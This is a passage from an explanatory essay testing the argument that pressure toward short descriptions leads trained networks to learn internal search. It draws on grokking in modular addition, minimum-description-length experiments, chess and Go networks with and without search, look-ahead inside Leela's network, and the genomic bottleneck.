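The researchers then worked out what the trained network computes. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle with 113 positions. Adding 100 and 50 means turning by 100 positions and then by 50 more, which passes the starting point and ends at 37, the correct remainder. The network represents each rotation by its sine and cosine, and combines the two rotations with the standard trigonometric identity

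cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on the cosine of the angle between *c* and the sum. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so the correct answer scores highest. On a single circle the next position would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one, which is hard to tell apart. The network therefore uses five circles, which arrange the numbers in different orders, so an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another.

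Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting the five frequencies that correspond to these circles from the network's output, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead deleted everything else, its error dropped by 70 percent, because the rest was mostly noise. Every network they examined that had trained with weight decay and learned to handle unseen pairs used some version of the circle-based method.

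The same deletions, applied during training, showed how the change happened. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, although its accuracy on both training and unseen pairs barely changed. From then to about pass 14,000, the memorized answers disappeared and the total size of the weights fell sharply. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in this last phase, although the algorithm had been in place thousands of passes earlier, while the memorized answers still interfered with it.

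This algorithm does not search. It scores all 113 possible answers and returns the best, but so does every network that chooses among fixed labels, including one that has memorized the answers. It computes the rotation that represents the sum before assigning the scores, which only translate that rotation into a number. It has no objective of its own and does not compare different ways of reaching the result. Here, pressure toward a compact solution eliminated the memorized table without producing an optimizer.

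### Why the table becomes more expensive

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why the algorithm replaces memorization. The paper uses "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into scores. The training error keeps falling as the network gives correct answers higher scores. Higher scores generally require larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights, and training with weight decay gradually moves weight from less efficient circuits to more efficient ones.

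Suppose a network has learned a set of examples and receives one more. If it computes answers with an algorithm, it already gives the right answer and its weights don't have to change. If it looks answers up in a table, it almost always has to add an entry, which takes larger weights. The table's weights therefore grow with the number of examples, while the algorithm needs the same weights for a hundred examples or ten thousand. The table should need smaller weights for a handful of examples, and the algorithm should need smaller weights above some critical number.

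For the delay to occur, the algorithm must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues used a simulation that contained no algorithm to test whether these conditions are enough. It had two fixed tables, one with correct answers for unseen inputs and one with wrong answers. The correct table needed weights with a norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 1 and the other needed 2, so the weight decay penalty was four times as large for the wrong table. When the correct table was slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When the correct table needed larger weights than the wrong one, it never took over, and when both were equally fast to learn, there was no delay. In this account, weight decay selects by the size of the weights and the rate at which training can increase them, and whether a circuit is a short program matters only through its effect on those two quantities.

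They then measured how large the weights had to be in real networks on the same addition task. To isolate the table, they trained networks on random answers, which no rule can produce. To isolate the algorithm, they used networks in which more than 95 percent of the output came from the trigonometric waves. For a given score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the data set grew, but the networks using the algorithm did not. The required size varied considerably with the random starting weights, and some tables needed smaller weights than the algorithm.

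The theory also made an untested prediction. If a network that has learned the rule continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, the table incurs a smaller weight penalty than the rule, so the network should go back to memorizing. On small enough subsets, accuracy on unseen pairs did fall from 100 percent to almost zero, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. It is strong evidence for their account, because a theory in which networks drift toward general rules over time would not predict it. As they had also predicted, the drop came at the same data set size for every strength of weight decay they tried, since stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both solutions together.

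Near the critical number of training examples, a network might keep a mixture of memorizing and computing. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six ended with accuracy on unseen pairs well above chance but well short of perfect. One reached 83 percent. Networks starting from random weights reached about 70 percent with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that already knew the rule kept that level with only 800 to 1,000. The paper concluded that the idea of a single critical number is "oversimplified", because the starting point affects which circuits training finds.

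### Is the size of the weights the real cause?

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of their account is its reliance on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent's bias toward simple functions has a similar effect and adds to that of weight decay.

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without regularization. The networks did grok with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, but not with L1 regularization at any of the three strengths they tried. They guessed that L1 concentrates the computation in a few neurons, whereas the trigonometric algorithm needs to spread it out. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found grokking under L1 and under a penalty that favors weight matrices with few independent directions. So L1 does not always prevent grokking,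 but the kind of penalty can determine whether training finds a particular algorithm.

Other results cast doubt on whether the weights need to shrink at all. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which networks learned modular addition without weight decay while their weights grew. In *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025), a "teacher" network learned the rule for addition modulo 113, and a "student" network then learned addition modulo 107 by imitating the probabilities that the teacher assigned to its answers. The student learned the rule without weight decay, and its weights kept growing. A network trained without a teacher or weight decay did not grok within 15,000 iterations. The teacher's probabilities contained information about the rule that the bare answers lacked, so the experiment shows that a network can acquire a rule from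 another network without weight decay, but it is much weaker evidence about how a network finds the rule in the first place.

Singh and colleagues also put the critical amount of data at about 25 percent of the possible pairs and described generalization below it as impossible. One of Varma's networks learned addition modulo 113 perfectly from 12 percent of the pairs, but it took about 18 million passes through the data, while Singh's longest runs lasted 30,000. The two groups trained their networks somewhat differently, but Varma's result suggests that the 25 percent threshold mostly reflects the length of Singh's runs.

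By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared five networks of the same width and found that all began to generalize when their weights had shrunk to a similar size. The type of neuron affected only how quickly they reached that size. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) argues that weight size determines how long the delay lasts, but does not claim that it is always the cause. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a study in which too little weight decay left networks with their memorized answers and too much prevented them from forming the representation the rule needs.

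The trigonometric method has held up better than any single explanation of the delay. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating network that learned modular addition with pictures. The method's details vary, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers to add, and that transformers used far fewer. Different training settings could also produce a different mechanism.

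The most important fact for the compression argument is that the algorithm's description doesn't get longer as the data grows. A search has the same advantage over a table, because it also handles new cases without storing them. If a fixed rule and a search both answer every case correctly, new training examples lengthen neither description, so more data cannot favor one over the other. More data can favor the search only if the rule fails on some cases and the network has to store a growing list of exceptions. The choice between a perfect rule and a perfect search would depend on which needs smaller weights, and searching has no benefit for modular addition.

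Varma and colleagues add that their explanation relies on a large gap between the two kinds of circuit, with no intermediate circuits. A language model needs many mechanisms, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast the model learns them. Training such a model may never involve a simple choice between one table and one algorithm.

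### Penalizing description length directly

The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, sets a penalty that really is about length. It selects the model that minimizes

bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data with the model's help.

The second term is the usual training error, measured in bits. A network that memorizes the data makes this term small but the first large, while a network that ignores the patterns in the data does the reverse.

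Abudy and colleagues encoded a network as a list of its units, their types and their connections, with every weight written as a fraction. They tested the penalty on six sets of strings. In the simplest, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, and another set adds an equal number of *c*'s. Two contain correctly matched brackets, of one kind or of two kinds. The last two contain nested sums of 1s, such as ((1+1)+1), and sentences from a tiny fragment of English, such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. To get the probabilities exactly right, it has to count or, for the harder sets, keep track of which brackets or clauses are still open.

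Gradient descent can't minimize the length of a list of fractions, because the length jumps when a weight changes slightly. The experiment instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the better totals. The starting population included one network that already solved the task, so the experiment tested whether each penalty keeps a correct solution, not whether training can find one.

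The table gives the lengths of that starting network and of the one the description-length penalty selected, and how much worse than the theoretical optimum each method's network did on test strings.

| Strings | Starting network (bits) | Selected network (bits) | Error with description length | Error with L1 | Error with L2 | Error with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal *a*'s and *b*'s | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
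| Equal *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Fragment of English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

The slightly negative figure arises because the test set is finite. Even in runs with no penalty, the researchers limited networks to three times the length of the correct one. In many of the runs without the description-length penalty, including the L1 run with an error of 0.2 percent, the selected network gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred. This would make its error infinite, so the researchers replaced the zero with a tiny probability.

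The starting network for one kind of bracket came from an earlier run with the same penalty, so the penalty unsurprisingly kept it. The last three sets are more informative because the penalty cut the network's length by 44 to 55 percent.

The task with two kinds of bracket shows how the objective trades accuracy for a shorter description. The starting network took 579 bits and the training data 2,122, totaling 2,701. The selected network took 327 bits and the data 2,130, totaling 2,457. The objective favored this slightly wrong network because its errors added only nine bits to the data, while its shorter description saved 252. If the errors stayed equally frequent, it would take about 29 times as much data for the starting network to have the lower total.

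In a second experiment, the genetic algorithm could change the weights but not the structure. Networks trained with the description-length penalty stayed within 0.8 percent of the optimum on every task. On the fragment of English, those trained with L2 or no penalty ended up almost 40 percent above it.

The third experiment used gradient descent with L1, L2 or no penalty on the three simplest tasks. It started from correct weights and moved away from them every time. Most of the losses in accuracy were small, at most about four percentage points, and they were larger with a penalty than without one. The experiment tested only one strength of each penalty, so a weaker one might have done better. Description length grew far more. For equal numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s, the weights went from 274 bits to more than 5,500. Gradient descent turns a weight of exactly 1 into something like 1.0003, which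 hardly changes its size or the network's behavior but takes a much longer fraction to write down.

The networks that the penalty selected implement compact algorithms, like the network in the grokking experiments. Some count or keep a stack, which is a list of open brackets with the most recent first. None of the six tasks rewards comparing alternatives, so the experiments can't show whether a penalty on length would favor search on a task that does.

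### Could developers use such a penalty at scale?

Each run of the genetic algorithm used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, and the longest description of a starting network was 967 bits. A trillion 16-bit weights take up more than ten billion times as many bits. Abudy and colleagues suggest scaling up with either faster hardware for training without gradients or a smooth approximation of the penalty that gradient descent can optimize. They have not tested the penalty on transformers.

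The simplest stand-in for a model's description length is the number of weights times the bits per weight, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives as one way to measure it. For a network of fixed size, this number stays the same during training, so it cannot favor one solution over another. It also greatly overstates the length of most networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that large networks are often highly compressible, and finds that a gap remains between the theory of program length and the penalties developers can compute.

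A variational code is longer when the network needs its weights to be more precise, as measured by how far the trained weights differ from an initial guess. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed this code in 1993, and gradient descent can minimize its length. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that variational codes are often much longer than necessary.

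Blier and Ollivier got much tighter estimates from prequential coding, which encodes the data one example at a time. The network predicts each answer before it trains on it, and the answer takes more bits to encode when the network gave it a lower probability. In addition modulo 113, a network that can only memorize needs about 6.8 bits for every new pair. One that learns the rule needs about the same until it works the rule out, and almost none afterwards. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the method is practical for large networks because it never has to describe the model. For the same reason, it gives no separate figure for the length of the model, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) says that researchers still have no clear way to calculate one. Classical formulas don't help because they assume that every setting of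 the weights produces a different behavior, which is false for neural networks, as Urdshals and colleagues explain.

Developers of language models can already use rough approximations of description length. *Curvature-Weighted Capacity Allocation* (2026) uses an objective modeled on description length to decide which layers of a language model to enlarge and which to prune. The paper describes this objective as a substitute for an exact code length. A method of this kind can shift capacity between layers, but it does not measure whether the algorithm those layers implement is short.

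Even with an exact penalty on description length, which programs count as short would depend on the encoding. If the encoding lists each transformer layer's weights separately, a long search's description would grow with every repetition of its loop. An encoding that records identical layers only once would include the loop a single time, and the same search could become one of the shortest policies available.

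## Compact policies that are neither tables nor searches

The networks that learned modular addition replaced the memorized table with trigonometry, not a search. The compression argument therefore depends on the claim, part of its fourth premise, that no equally good short policy works without search. Board games are a good test of this claim because researchers have built tables, search programs and search-free networks for the same games and can measure how well each plays.

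### How a policy can be short without searching

A policy can score features that many situations share. Chess beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. These five numbers give a rough estimate of who is ahead in any of the 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. Adding another feature, such as how exposed the king is, improves the estimate and takes a few more numbers, not another entry for every position.

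A rule can also cover many situations by ignoring most of their details. In chess, a knight forks two valuable pieces when it attacks both at once, and the opponent can usually save only one. To recognize a fork, a rule needs to check only the squares the knight attacks, at most eight, wherever the other pieces stand. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses the fork as its example of a heuristic that a network might learn from the geometry of the board alone. Chapman's block-stacking program saved space in the same way.

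Some problems can be solved by direct computation. Gauss-Jordan elimination, Vendrov's example, subtracts equations from one another until each contains a single unknown. If *x* + *y* = 5 and *x* − *y* = 1, subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*y* = 4, so *y* is 2 and *x* is 3. For ten equations with ten unknowns, written with single digits, there are 10^110 possible problems, far too many for a table. A blind search through whole-number solutions from 0 to 9 would have to check up to 10 billion candidates. Elimination takes roughly a thousand additions and multiplications, and its program is about as short as the search program.

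Whether such a shortcut exists can depend on small details of the task. A commenter on the online version of the argument by Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that 3-SAT, the problem behind the theorems about small and fast plans, becomes easy if each clause has only two parts. The clause "*a* or *b*" means that if *a* is false, *b* must be true. A program can follow these implications from variable to variable, and the formula has no solution exactly when, for some variable, assuming it is true forces it to be false and assuming it is false forces it to be true. With three parts per clause, a false *a* leaves a choice between *b* and *c*, so the chain of implications branches and this shortcut no longer works.

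### The 2019 claim about chess and Go

Nobody knows a direct computation for chess or Go, and Hubinger and colleagues used these games as their main evidence that search is sometimes necessary. They thought that most networks of the time were "highly-tuned heuristics", because developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which makes it efficient to do the optimizing in advance. They argued that this approach does not scale to chess, shogi and Go, where the best programs used a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. They thought an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

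A commenter disputed this, arguing that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned all three games by playing against itself, would be very good even with its tree search switched off and would keep improving with a larger network. The commenter thought that with enough capacity and training, "a very large bundle of learned heuristics" could play chess well. One of the paper's authors replied that he believed AlphaZero without search played at the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. He suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The commenter thought instead that if the current network did search, a larger one with the same training might stop, because it would have room for more heuristics.

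Another participant offered a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and after each turn a standard scrambling function, SHA-256, replaces the string with an unpredictable one. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the string is 1. If the game always starts with an empty string, a small table is enough, because the first player faces at most 31 situations if they follow the table. If a single player starts from a random string, no table is large enough and the scrambling leaves no pattern to learn, but trying letter sequences works well because about half of the 1,024 possible sequences win. The first commenter agreed and limited the claim about heuristics to "realistic" tasks, which they did not know how to define.

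### Go and chess with the search switched off

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, whose network takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. In every training game, a tree search used these outputs to simulate 1,600 continuations before each move. Training then adjusted the network's move probabilities to match the result of the search, so the network in effect learned to give in one forward pass the answer that 1,600 simulations had produced. The training objective also included an L2 penalty on the weights.

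AlphaGo Zero's final network had 40 blocks of layers and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. With five seconds of search per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. Without search, playing the move it gave the highest probability, the network reached 3,055. That is 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion using a tree search running on 176 graphics processors. One forward pass was therefore enough for very strong play, although search added 2,130 points.

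Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) trained chess networks to copy an existing search program rather than using self-play. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spent 50 milliseconds judging each legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This gave 15.3 billion judgments and would have taken a single process about 8,864 days. Transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million weights then learned to predict these judgments, which were winning chances sorted into 128 bands. To choose a move, the researchers ran the network once for each legal move and picked the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

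The network was much too small to store this training data as a table. Each judgment is one of 128 bands, which takes 7 bits to specify, so a plain list of the judgments would take 107 billion bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, the rate Morris and colleagues measured, 270 million weights can hold about 970 million bits, less than a hundredth of that. Even a list of only the best move in each of the 530 million positions would be six times too large. A list would also be of little use because almost every new game soon reaches positions that no training game contained. Only 1.33 percent of the 10,000 test puzzles began from a position in the training set.

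Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament in which each pair of programs played 400 games.

| Player | How it chose a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Scored each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Scored each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
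| Leela Chess Zero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | Scored each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Tree search, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. The ratings hold only within this group of players. On Lichess, the transformer reached 2895 against humans, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. When a game was overwhelmingly won, the transformer tended to drift between winning plans, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top moves. AlphaZero's network in a single pass rated 522 points below the transformer, so the guess that the network played like an International Master was probably too high.

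Puzzle scores also depend on how the network is trained. The first version of the large transformer fell short of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports closing the gap by changing only the training target, spreading each judgment over neighboring bands instead of assigning it to a single one. The original shortfall therefore did not show that solving these puzzles requires a tree search.

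### One move deep

The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues is search-free only in a loose sense. Scoring every legal move and playing the best one meets the narrow definition of search, for plans one move long. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, call this a search of depth 1. But Ruoss and colleagues hand-wrote the few lines of code that compare the moves' scores, so this is not an example of training producing a search.

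A network that picks its move in a single pass is a cleaner test. Monroe and Chalmers trained one with 243 million weights on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself using tree search. They gave each square of the board its own token and let the network learn how squares relate, since a bishop affects a whole diagonal and not just the squares next to it. In a single pass, the network reached 2347 on a scale where the 270-million-weight transformer has 2299, and it used about a thirtieth of the computation. Scoring every legal move instead raised it to 2385, a gain of 38 points for about 20 times as much computation. The same change had gained AlphaZero 215 points and Leela 126 in the tournament. The networks differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but a search of depth 1 seems to add little when the single pass is strong enough.

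Monroe and Chalmers also trained a network with only 6 million weights, which reached 2105 in a single pass. At 3.6 bits per weight, it holds about 2.7 megabytes. The seven-piece endgame tables take up about seven million times as much space and cover no opening positions. Unlike the tables, the network doesn't play perfectly, but it is very small for a policy that covers the whole game.

A single pass did better than a deep search in a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can never break. The game is then a draw even though one side has more pieces. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated a fortress as clearly winning for itself. The large network gave a probability of 92.8 percent to the only move that holds the draw and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Looking further ahead helps little in a fortress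 because nothing changes, but a learned feature can detect the arrangement.

### What a search adds to a short program

The tournament also provides some of the best evidence for the compression argument. Adding a tree search to Leela's network gained 566 points and hardly lengthened the program, while doubling the transformer from 136 to 270 million weights gained only 40. At that rate, the transformer would need about ten more doublings, or nearly 300 billion weights, to match the Stockfish version that supplied its training data. This extrapolation is crude, and the gains were already shrinking, from about 60 points per doubling between the two smaller networks. But in chess, a network with a search clearly needs a much shorter description to reach a given strength than a network without one.

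But a single forward pass can't use this advantage, because it would need a separate copy of the network, or of something nearly as good, for each simulation. So the fourth premise fails in chess for moderately strong play, which small networks can manage without search. For the strongest play, a short policy needs search, but nobody has fitted that search into one pass.

This division of labor has held since. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the top engines' ratings in April 2026 as 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, both with search. These ratings come from matches between engines and aren't directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Work on search-free networks continues. For example, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trains one on the judgments of Stockfish 17. The 2026 paper also reports that no language model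 that reasons in text before each move was known to have reached competition level by April 2026.

### Looking ahead inside a single pass

Strong play in one pass could come from heuristics, internal look-ahead or a mixture. Jenner and colleagues examined the network of an older version of Leela, with 15 layers and 109 million weights, to find out which. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

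In the first test, the researchers made a small change to a position, such as adding or removing a piece, so that the best move no longer worked. They ran the network on both positions and copied the internal numbers for a single square from the changed run into the original one. If the network's answer got much worse, that square's numbers had held something important. Copying had little effect for most squares. But for the square of the player's second move in the solution (h4 in the example), copying at layer 10 reduced the odds of the right answer as much as a fall in probability from 50 to 13 percent would. Among the 61 squares with no special role, the largest effect was less than a third of that, measured in log odds.

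Jenner and colleagues also found a single connection that often carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the immediate one. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, cut the odds of the right answer by more than three quarters in over a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a small separate model to predict the later move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when the network had random weights.

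These results are strong evidence that the network computes a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that it searches, because the researchers followed only the correct line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with others. The puzzles were also a small set chosen to be difficult, and the evidence was weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In ordinary positions, the network may rely on heuristics alone.

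Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, not only the best one, which comes closer to search. How far and how much the network looks ahead varies greatly by position, whereas a procedure like breadth-first search of a maze would behave more uniformly.

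Even when the look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, to see whether look-ahead breaks down there or runs normally and is then overridden by something else. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", points to the second explanation, where priors are learned tendencies about which moves are usually good. On that account, the network contains both heuristics and look-ahead, but training has not made the look-ahead decisive.

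### Candidates without a comparison of outcomes

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how a newer Leela network treats candidate moves. They broke its computation into features, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square", and measured how much a move's probability changed when they switched each feature off. For the two most likely moves in a position, they compared the 100 features that most influenced each. On average the two sets overlapped by only 7 percent, and by less than 2 percent when the network clearly preferred one move. Features in one move's set strongly affected one another but hardly affected those in the other set. In later layers, the influential features were concentrated on the squares where the move starts and ends, and the network's last step computes each move's score from those two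 squares.

The network therefore does something like scoring candidates side by side. But a large collection of separate rules, each raising or lowering the score of particular moves, would produce the same pattern. A search would also have to predict the position each move leads to and judge it against an objective. Lin and colleagues found features that are active when the network's estimate of the result is very high or very low, so the network represents something like an objective. Their experiments don't show that it applies this estimate to hypothetical future positions.

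One of their examples suggests that it often doesn't. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for a pawn capture. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns that seemed irrelevant to the mate, the probability rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the low initial probability to features related to defense, which had too much influence on the result. A program that tries every legal move and checks whether it gives checkmate needs little more than the rules of chess and would always find this mate. The network has room for many thousands of programs of that length, but training had not given it a reliable version of even this very short search.

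## The genome as a compressed description of the brain

Evolution is the standard example of an optimizer that produced another optimizer, because it produced people, who plan. It also works under an extreme version of the pressure toward short descriptions. Gradient descent adjusts each weight of a network directly, but evolution can change the brain's inherited structure only by changing the genome, and the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Brains are therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether this pressure leads to search.

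### How much fits into a genome

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, so each can carry two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated the length of a full list of the brain's connections. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and each has more than 1,000 synapses, the points where one neuron connects to another. Picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10^14 connections takes about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection. *Lost in translation* uses only one bit per synapse, which still gives about 17,000 times what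 the genome can hold.

Both comparisons assume that every nucleotide helps to describe the brain, which overstates the genome's capacity to do so. Biologists disagree about how much of the genome has any function, and the functional part also has to build the rest of the body. If a tenth of the genome were functional, that part's capacity would be 75 megabytes, and Zador's list would be about 6 million times too long to fit.

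A small animal's genome could be large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million nucleotides, or 200 million bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a grid with one bit for every pair of neurons would take about 90,000 bits, less than a two-thousandth of that genome. In an inbred strain, the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm. Zador concludes that a genome can encode a lookup table of connections for an animal with so few neurons. But showing that a list would fit doesn't prove that the worm's genome contains one.

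This table lists connections, which correspond to a network's weights, whatever policy those weights implement. The table in the compression argument instead lists an action for every situation. The mismatch between genome and brain, known as the genomic bottleneck, therefore shows that the genome doesn't store the weights one by one, but not how the resulting brain chooses its actions.

The bottleneck also doesn't mean that the genome contains a compressed copy of any particular adult brain. Many wirings may work equally well, and chance and experience can determine the details. *Lost in translation* infers that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person.

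### Zador's argument for wiring rules

Zador argues that animals can do so much with so little training because most of their behavior comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and mice raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. Other things being equal, a species that performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up.

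A mammal's genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so Zador concludes that it must contain rules for wiring them. A very short rule can apply to any number of neurons. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbors" produces a grid of any size. His other example is to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. This rule is short because it leaves the connections to be found by optimization while the network is forming, so it amounts to a training procedure. The finished network might choose its moves by search or by heuristics.

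The genome also has to prepare the animal to learn. Rats form "place cells", neurons that become active at particular locations, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to form a map of place cells is innate, but each new environment produces a new map. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees but must learn where the local fruit groves are. Zador argues that animals learn because environments change too quickly for innate behavior to keep up. Such change would favor learning even if genomes could store unlimited information, because no ancestor could have known where this year's fruit would grow.

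The human genome may not have had to be so small. It is about average for a mammal, but the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. Zador therefore suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it acts like regularization and favors general rules over details that hold only for one environment. Even a genome the size of the lungfish's would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain.

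How short a rule can be depends on what carries it out. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs something similar from them. The developing embryo does the reconstructing. They reject the idea of a blueprint, because no part of the DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body. They think much of the information comes from the way cells organize themselves, so the genome doesn't have to contain it. In the terms of Kolmogorov complexity, cells and their chemistry are the interpreter, and they contribute so much that the genome's 6 billion bits are only part of the description.

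### The information funnel

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and that this "information funnel" creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. They thought the pressure might favor mesa-optimizers, for the same reason as in their compression argument. Deep learning selects weights directly, so it has no such funnel, but one could appear if a training process had to learn a single method for designing networks that work on many different problems.

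In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov agrees that evolution selects for low Kolmogorov complexity because of the genomic bottleneck, but he draws the opposite conclusion about machine learning because current networks have far more weights than they need. On this view, the fact that humans plan is poor evidence about what gradient descent will produce.

There are two further reasons to expect the funnel to favor search more than ordinary training does. First, a feedforward network has to store each repetition of a loop in separate weights, but a genome can describe a piece of circuitry once and have development copy it. Second, an animal can learn most of its world model after birth, so the genome's description of a search policy needs to include only the search procedure, the objective, and the means of learning the model.

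These reasons apply only if the funnel responds to fairly small savings. In the delivery robot example, search saved 40,000 bits compared with a set of rules. That is 20,000 nucleotides, or one part in 150,000 of the human genome. Genomes can also grow, as the lungfish shows. Natural selection may not respond to such a small difference in length.

Human planning has another possible explanation. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution mainly to illustrate their argument about diverse environments, which doesn't depend on a preference for brevity. Evolution has to spread its optimization over all the situations a species may meet, so policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, have to be very simple. Animals with nervous systems can optimize using immediate information from their surroundings. Both this argument and the funnel predict that humans plan, so the human case can't show which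 is right.

### A small network that generates a larger one

Experiments can vary the size of an artificial genome, but they can't vary genome size in the history of life. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small "genomic" network to produce the weights of a larger one. In their first experiment, each neuron in the larger network had a ten-digit binary label. The genomic network received the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced all the weights.

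The researchers briefly trained the larger network on its task, then trained the genomic network to imitate the resulting weights. They rebuilt the larger network with the imitated weights and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the first experiment. The main test was how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training, which corresponds to an animal's innate ability. Compression here means the ratio between the numbers of weights in the two networks.

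| Task | Weights in the larger network | Compression | Score at "birth" | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
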